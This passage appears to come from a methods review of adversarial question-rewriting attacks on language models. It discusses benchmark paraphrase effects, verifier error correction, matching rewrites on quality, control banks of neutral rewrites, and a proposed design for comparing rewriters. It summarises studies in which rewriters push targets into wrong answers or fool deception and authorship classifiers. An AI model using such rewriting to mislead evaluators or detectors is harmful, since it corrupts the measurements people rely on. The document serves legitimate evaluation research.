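On questions where the first two answers agreed, rewriting lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 0.8 to 2.3 points on three benchmarks. Simplifying can also make a question unanswerable. One rewrite left out all the membership numbers needed to find the probability that a member of a football club also belongs to a table tennis club.

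*An Analysis of the Impact of Problem Paraphrasing* (Han, Seo and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve types of paraphrase drawn from research on mathematics teaching, such as reordering sentences, renaming variables and breaking a problem into steps. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and a human reviewer and the same model checked them. The table shows accuracy on 500 problems from MATH when paraphrases replaced the original question.

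| Model | Original | One paraphrase | Five paraphrases together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.40 | 42.80 | 50.20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.13 | 67.87 | 69.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.27 | 68.40 | 68.47 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 77.20 | 73.19 | 74.33 |
| GPT-4o | 67.07 | 64.67 | 66.80 |

The weakest model gained most, and the strongest lost a few points. The comparison favors the small Llama model, because Han and colleagues chose the five best rewrite types based on that model's results on the same problems. One of those types breaks the problem into steps, which does part of the solving. A change in score doesn't measure robustness if it happens because the rewrite made the question easier or harder.

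Whether rewriting raises or lowers a model's score depends heavily on what the rewriter is told to do. RIDE-8B, whose rewrites lowered most models' scores, was built from Qwen3-8B, which is also one of the models that Lin and colleagues had simplify questions for themselves. A more capable rewriter is presumably better at either task. When told to introduce complexity, GPT-4o causes more failures than Qwen2.5-32B, but it may simply be following the instruction better. Only a comparison with a shared bank of neutral rewrites can show how much of the loss comes from rewording alone.

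## How to compare rewriters with rewrite quality held fixed

A raw failure rate rises both when a rewriter finds a target's weak spots and when the rewriter spoils questions, so a fair comparison has to separate these two causes.

### Splitting the difference between two rewriters

If a share v of the rewrites that pass the verifier are valid, and the target fails valid ones at rate f and invalid ones at rate g, the measured failure rate is, as before,

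F = v × f + (1 − v) × g

Suppose a strong rewriter's valid questions defeat the target twice as often as a weak rewriter's, and the strong rewriter also spoils fewer questions.

| | Weak rewriter | Strong rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| Valid share of rewrites (v) | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Failure rate on valid rewrites (f) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Counted failures on invalid rewrites (g) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Measured failure rate (F) | 24.0% | 21.8% |
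| Failures on valid rewrites only (v × f) | 8.0% | 19.4% |

The better attacker looks worse. Spoiled questions supply two-thirds of the weak rewriter's successes and about a ninth of the strong one's.

With S for the strong rewriter, W for the weak one, and a bar for the average of the two, the difference splits exactly into two parts:

F_S − F_W = v̄ × (f_S − f_W) − (g − f̄) × (v_S − v_W)

In the first part, the strong rewriter gains 8.85 points (0.885 × 0.10) by finding more failures on valid questions. In the second, it loses 11.05 points (0.65 × 0.17) by spoiling fewer questions. Together they leave it 2.2 points behind. If g also differs between the rewriters, the split has a third part, (1 − v̄) × (g_S − g_W).

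Holding quality fixed means giving both rewriters the same v. If 97% of each rewriter's questions were valid, the strong rewriter would lead 21.8% to 12.1%. If 80% were valid, it would lead 32.0% to 24.0%.

Auditing only the counted successes isn't enough to calculate this split. For the weak rewriter, such an audit would show that a third of the successes are valid, so v × f = 8.0%. But that product could come from v = 0.80 and f = 0.10, or from v = 0.40 and f = 0.20. To distinguish these cases, auditors also have to read a random sample of the accepted rewrites that the target answered correctly.

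The product v × f measures how many fair failures a rewriter delivers, while f alone is closer to measuring whether it exposes more fragility. But f can mislead if a rewriter attempts bold changes and spoils most of them. Its valid rewrites are then mainly mild, so f understates how well the bold changes would work if carried out properly.

### How much invalidity would undo MaSTer's result

GPT-4o had a higher failure rate than Qwen2.5-32B on all three of the larger targets, but Hou and colleagues report no audit of GPT-4o's rewrites. It is still possible to calculate how bad those rewrites would have to be for the lead to disappear. If 98% of the successes with the Qwen rewriter are valid, as in the human audit of MaSTer's verifier, the break-even share for GPT-4o is

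0.98 × failure rate with Qwen2.5-32B / failure rate with GPT-4o

| Target | GPT-4o's lead vanishes if its valid share falls to | Invalid successes this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 70% | about 32 of 106 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74% | about 23 of 88 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92% | about 7 of 87 |

For the three targets combined, the threshold is 78%. GPT-4o's successes would need to be flawed about eleven times as often as the Qwen rewriter's. That seems unlikely, because the problems are grade-school arithmetic and the same verifier checks both rewriters. The lead on Qwen2.5-72B is much less secure. Far more of GPT-4.1's successes in *AtomEval* were flawed, but no verifier had screened those rewrites.

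Among other assumptions, the calculation counts a question as passed if its success turns out to be invalid, although a longer search might have found a valid one. If 30% of such questions would have produced a valid success later, the threshold falls from 70% to 58% for Gemma3-27B and from 92% to 90% for Qwen2.5-72B.

The 98% may also be too high for targets this robust. If the Qwen rewriter's true share were 90%, the three thresholds would be 65%, 68% and 85%. The calculation assumes that the verifier recognizes the same share of each rewriter's fair successes. If it wrongly rejected a larger share of GPT-4o's, GPT-4o's published lead would be too small. A valid rewrite can still be harder than the original question, and break-even figures for validity don't account for that.

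A small audit could settle most of this. If people read 60 of GPT-4o's successes on Gemma3-27B and upheld 57, the 95% interval for the valid share would be about 86% to 98%, well above the threshold of 70%. The same result on Qwen2.5-72B would be inconclusive, but GPT-4o has only 87 successes there, so people could read them all.

### Correcting for the verifier's mistakes

Researchers who can't read every rewrite can measure the verifier's errors on a sample and correct its totals. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes out a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

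θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For rewriting attacks, θ is the true share of rewrites that are valid successes, and p is the share that the verifier counts as successes. The verifier's recall, q₁, is the share of valid successes that it accepts, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of other rewrites that it rejects. Both are estimated from human labels, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends intervals that include the uncertainty from both the labeled sample and the test itself.

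q₀ and q₁ can differ between rewriters, so measuring them once and using them for every rewriter can distort the comparison. In the made-up example below, the verifier misses more of the strong rewriter's fair successes.

| | Weak rewriter | Strong rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of valid successes | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Verifier's recall | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Verifier's specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
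| Rate the verifier reports | 22.0% | 20.6% |
| Corrected with the weak rewriter's error rates | 20.0% | 18.4% |
| Corrected with each rewriter's own error rates | 20.0% | 24.0% |

The shared correction keeps the wrong order, and the corrected figures look more trustworthy than the raw ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data, using language models to judge the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro questions. The formula's denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, measures how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. A correction shared between the two models then produced a negative difference in biology accuracy with high confidence,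 although the true difference was positive.

Each rewriter needs enough human labels of its own. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. When there are few labels, the raw rate and the audit are more informative than the corrected rate.

### Comparing rewrites of equal faithfulness

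Another approach is to compare rewriters only on rewrites of similar quality. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, did this for several methods of rewriting summaries to mislead a classifier. They scored every rewrite with AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well a text agrees with its source document, and sorted all methods' rewrites into the same score bands. They calculated each method's success rate within each band, then averaged these rates across bands using the same weights for every method.

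A made-up example with two bands shows how this can change the order.

| | Careful rewriter | Clumsy rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rewrites in the high band | 80% | 30% |
| Success in the high band | 20% | 15% |
| Success in the low band | 60% | 55% |
| Raw success | 28% | 43% |
| Success with equal weights | 40% | 35% |

The clumsy rewriter has the higher overall success rate because most of its rewrites fall in the quality band where success is easy. The careful rewriter has the higher success rate within each band.

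In the study, matching barely changed the success rate of the leading method, ForgePrint, which went from 60.8% to 60.6%. Its strongest published rival stayed at 33.1%. A third method, with much lower AlignScores, fell from 32.9% to 29.9%. Low faithfulness therefore explained some of the third method's success but, as far as AlignScore can detect, almost none of ForgePrint's lead.

Matching rewriters on a quality score holds quality fixed only if the score measures quality accurately. ForgePrint and another method had nearly the same average AlignScore, 0.659 and 0.658, yet a separate language model that judged a sample of news summaries passed 37% of ForgePrint's rewrites and 63% of the other method's. The average scores cover four kinds of text, so the two measurements don't describe exactly the same rewrites, but the gap is large. Among the rewrites that the judge passed, ForgePrint still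 led, succeeding 70.6% of the time compared with 37.6% for the other method. Yuan and colleagues didn't have people read the rewrites, so the judge could be wrong too.

It would be better to match rewritten questions on human verdicts of validity than on a similarity score. They would also be grouped into bands by length or number of solution steps, so that harder questions are compared with equally hard ones. Every band needs rewrites from both rewriters. If only the stronger model writes long valid questions, for example, those questions can't be compared with any from the weaker model.

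### Requiring other models to get it right

*Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* uses other models as a control. An edit to an MMLU question counts only if the target model answers the edited question wrong and two reference models still choose the answer in the key. This should remove faulty rewrites, as well as some that are harder for all models.

The table gives changes in accuracy, in points, when an attack that replaces single words was aimed at Mistral-7B.

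| Model | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (target) | −12 | −13 |
| Qwen2-7B (reference) | −6 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (reference) | −5 | +2 |

The target lost as much accuracy as before, while the references lost none. The rule weakened the attack in other tests. With Llama-3.2-3B as the target and the 1B model of the same family as the reference, the target's loss shrank from 17 points to 11. The test set has only 285 questions, and several of the other results with the rule cover only college chemistry, so the exact sizes matter less than the pattern. In a related experiment with whole paraphrases, a looser rule for the references let the new questions drift from the originals, and their meaning often changed.

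The same check is possible after an attack has finished. In MaSTer's transfer experiment, the rewrites that had made LLaMA-3.2-1B answer wrongly barely raised the DeepSeek model's error rate, so few of them can have had a wrong answer key. Nobody has reported this test for GPT-4o's successful rewrites, though a current frontier model could answer all 281 of them several times at little cost.

The rule throws out valid rewrites that expose a weakness the reference models share with the target, so it favors failures specific to one model. It can also let bad questions through by luck. If two models guess at random on a spoiled question with four options, both will choose the keyed answer one time in 16. Over 15 such rewrites, the chance that this happens at least once is 62%. It is therefore safer to use the reference models' answers to choose which rewrites people should read first than to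 accept or reject rewrites on those answers alone.

### Neutral rewrites and a private control bank

Some of the accuracy lost under attack would be lost under any rewording. Opoku and Banahene (2026) faced a related problem in *CleanScore*, which tested whether models score higher on a benchmark's published wording because they saw it in training. They compared accuracy on the original questions with accuracy on two fresh rewordings of each, which kept the numbers and the answer. But a fresh wording can be slightly harder for reasons unrelated to training, so they designed a control to measure how large a gap rewording produces by itself.

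To estimate it, they used a private control bank of 60 arithmetic and 40 science questions that had never been public. Each had a first version and two rewordings made under the same rules. No model could have seen the first versions, so any gap on the bank must come from the rewording or from chance. The interval for the part of the benchmark gap due to earlier exposure is

[L_Δ − U_C − ρ, U_Δ − L_C + ρ]

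- L_Δ and U_Δ are the lower and upper ends of the interval for the gap on the benchmark.
- L_C and U_C are the ends of the interval for the gap on the control bank.
- ρ is the stated margin for mismatch, the most by which the ordinary rewording gap on the benchmark could differ from the one on the control bank.

The formula also applies to attacks if the first gap is the accuracy drop under attack and the second is the drop on neutral rewrites. If the attack lowers accuracy by 20 to 30 points, neutral rewrites lower it by 4 to 10, and the margin is 2, the attack itself accounts for between 20 − 10 − 2 = 8 and 30 − 4 + 2 = 28 points of the drop.

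Neutral rewording had little effect on the five small open models that Opoku and Banahene tested on 200 GSM8K questions. When the models had enough room to finish their answers, their score changes on the fresh wordings ranged from a gain of 4.0 points to a loss of 3.8, and none was clearly different from zero. MaSTer's drops are far larger, but they come from up to 15 attempts per question, whereas Opoku and Banahene used one answer per wording, so subtracting one result from the other would be misleading.

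A single shared bank of neutral rewrites shows how much of each drop is due to rewording alone, but it can't change a comparison between rewriters, because subtracting the same number from both scores doesn't change the difference. Each rewriter also has to produce neutral rewrites to test whether a stronger model just writes in a style that targets handle less well. The useful figure is then the difference between the two rewriters' drops on attack rewrites, minus the difference between their drops on neutral rewrites.

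The method depends heavily on the margin. In simulations where the true mismatch was 5 points, the interval contained the right value 44.5% of the time with a margin of zero, 93.1% with a margin of 2.5, and 99.97% with a margin of 5. Its average width grew from 9.5 to 19.5 points. The benchmark data cannot show which margin is right, so Opoku and Banahene report results for several.

The test also often misses real effects. They claim an effect only if the interval above excludes zero. When they planted a ten-point effect in simulated audits of 200 questions, this rule detected it in 5% of the audits on arithmetic and 11% on science, mainly because the control bank was small. With 800 benchmark questions and 200 control questions, the rates rose to 58% and 87%. They recommend a control bank at least as large as the audit sample.

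Comparing an attack with neutral rewrites doesn't correct for the faults that the attack itself adds. A model told to introduce complexity will probably spoil more questions than the same model told to paraphrase, and the extra spoiled questions will still affect the measured difference between the two sets. Researchers therefore still need to check separately that the rewritten questions are valid.

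In the same study, Opoku and Banahene trained four small models on 100 GSM8K questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the training wording and by 19 points on unseen rewordings, compared with questions left out of training. A reference model that has learned a benchmark may therefore give the old answer to a rewrite that no longer supports it.

### Two kinds of attacker under the same rules

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a full comparison of this kind. People and Meta's Llama 3.3 each attacked a small classifier that labels written accounts of personal events as truthful or deceptive. Both had the same instructions, to reverse the label while keeping the meaning, and up to ten attempts with feedback from the classifier.

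A separate group of 349 people then rated how well the accounts fitted a short summary of the original event. As a group, the human rewrites fitted less well than the originals, while the model's rewrites fitted no worse. The researchers therefore dropped the 70 lowest-rated of the 293 human rewrites and kept all 278 of the model's.

Neither attacker was better overall. Llama 3.3 made 90.6% of the deceptive accounts pass as truthful, compared with 52.7% for people. People made 52.2% of the truthful accounts pass as deceptive, compared with 4.2% for the model. Averaging the two directions would have hidden these differences, and testing only one would have made one attacker look clearly better.

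The validity check could drop a person's poorly rated rewrite, but a similar one by the model stayed in the data. One cutoff for both would have been fairer. The length rule should also have been enforced for both attackers. The website enforced it for people, but the model could break it, and Pfründer and colleagues had to discard 52 of its 330 runs afterwards.

### A full design

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many claims about which attack works better are based on comparisons of unlike things or on measures with low validity. A study of rewriters could avoid both problems with the following steps. The sizes are suggestions.

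1. Test four rewriters against four targets, in all 16 combinations. Measure every model's capability on a benchmark that plays no other part in the study. With several levels of each, researchers can also check whether the failure rate depends only on the gap between rewriter and target.
2. Use the same 500 questions throughout. Choose questions with human-checked keys that every target answers correctly five times out of five. The results will then apply only to questions that all the targets find easy, but a difference in questions can't explain a difference between targets.
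3. Give every rewriter the same instructions, the same feedback and 15 attempts per question, in five streams of three. Let each stream run to its own first success instead of stopping all five, so that a flawed success in one stream doesn't prevent a fair one in another. Save every rewrite and report the failure rate after each number of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that changing the budgets of two attacks reversed their ranking.
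4. Use one verifier for all combinations, from a developer whose models are neither rewriters nor targets. Remove copies of the original question before they reach the target.
5. Run two controls for each target, the original question repeated and each rewriter's own neutral rewrites. Both need the same budget, stopping rule, temperature and scoring as the attack. Check in every arm how many answers reach the token limit. In the *CleanScore* audit, raising the limit from 320 to 768 tokens lifted Qwen2.5-7B's score on the original questions from 71% to 93%.
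6. For each rewriter, have people read 150 counted successes, 150 rewrites that the verifier rejected although the target's answer differed from the key, and 150 that the target answered correctly. Spread them over the four targets, with extra successes from the sturdiest one.
7. Retest every success five times, along with the neutral rewrites that the target failed, so that a failure has selected both groups.

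Readers in the audit shouldn't know which model wrote a question, which target answered it or what the verifier decided. The form for human labels in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the automatic judge's verdict, which the paper acknowledges pulls labels toward the judge. Readers should also solve each rewritten problem before they see the answer key, and note whether it takes more steps than the original.

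For each rewriter, we can calculate the verifier's precision and recall, as well as v and f, by weighting the three groups in the audit by how common each one is.

Because every rewriter attacks the same questions, the comparison can be paired. If one rewriter alone succeeds on b questions and the other alone on c, out of n, the standard error of the difference in their failure rates is

√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

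Against Gemma3-27B, GPT-4o succeeded on 106 of 300 questions and Qwen2.5-32B on 76. Suppose both had attacked the same questions and both had succeeded on 56 of them. Then only GPT-4o would have succeeded on 50 questions (b) and only Qwen2.5-32B on 20 (c). The standard error of the difference in success rates would be 2.7 points, compared with 3.7 for separate samples. At that rate of disagreement, 500 questions give about an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference, which is roughly the average that MaSTer found.

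The intervals for v and f must also account for uncertainty in the audit. A bootstrap does this by resampling questions with replacement, keeping all the results for each question together, resampling the human labels in the same way, and repeating the calculation a few thousand times. Researchers should choose the main figure beforehand, preferably the failure rate on valid rewrites that readers judged no harder than the original.

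The automated part of the experiment is affordable. The 16 combinations require 8,000 attacks, each on a single question. Bethany and colleagues paid $0.30 to $0.50 per claim for up to ten attempts. At that rate, the attacks would cost $2,400 to $4,000, though the longer search and the controls might multiply that several times. The audit covers 1,800 rewrites, fewer than the 2,400 that people read for *RePro*. If three readers each spent two minutes on every rewrite, it would take 180 hours in total.
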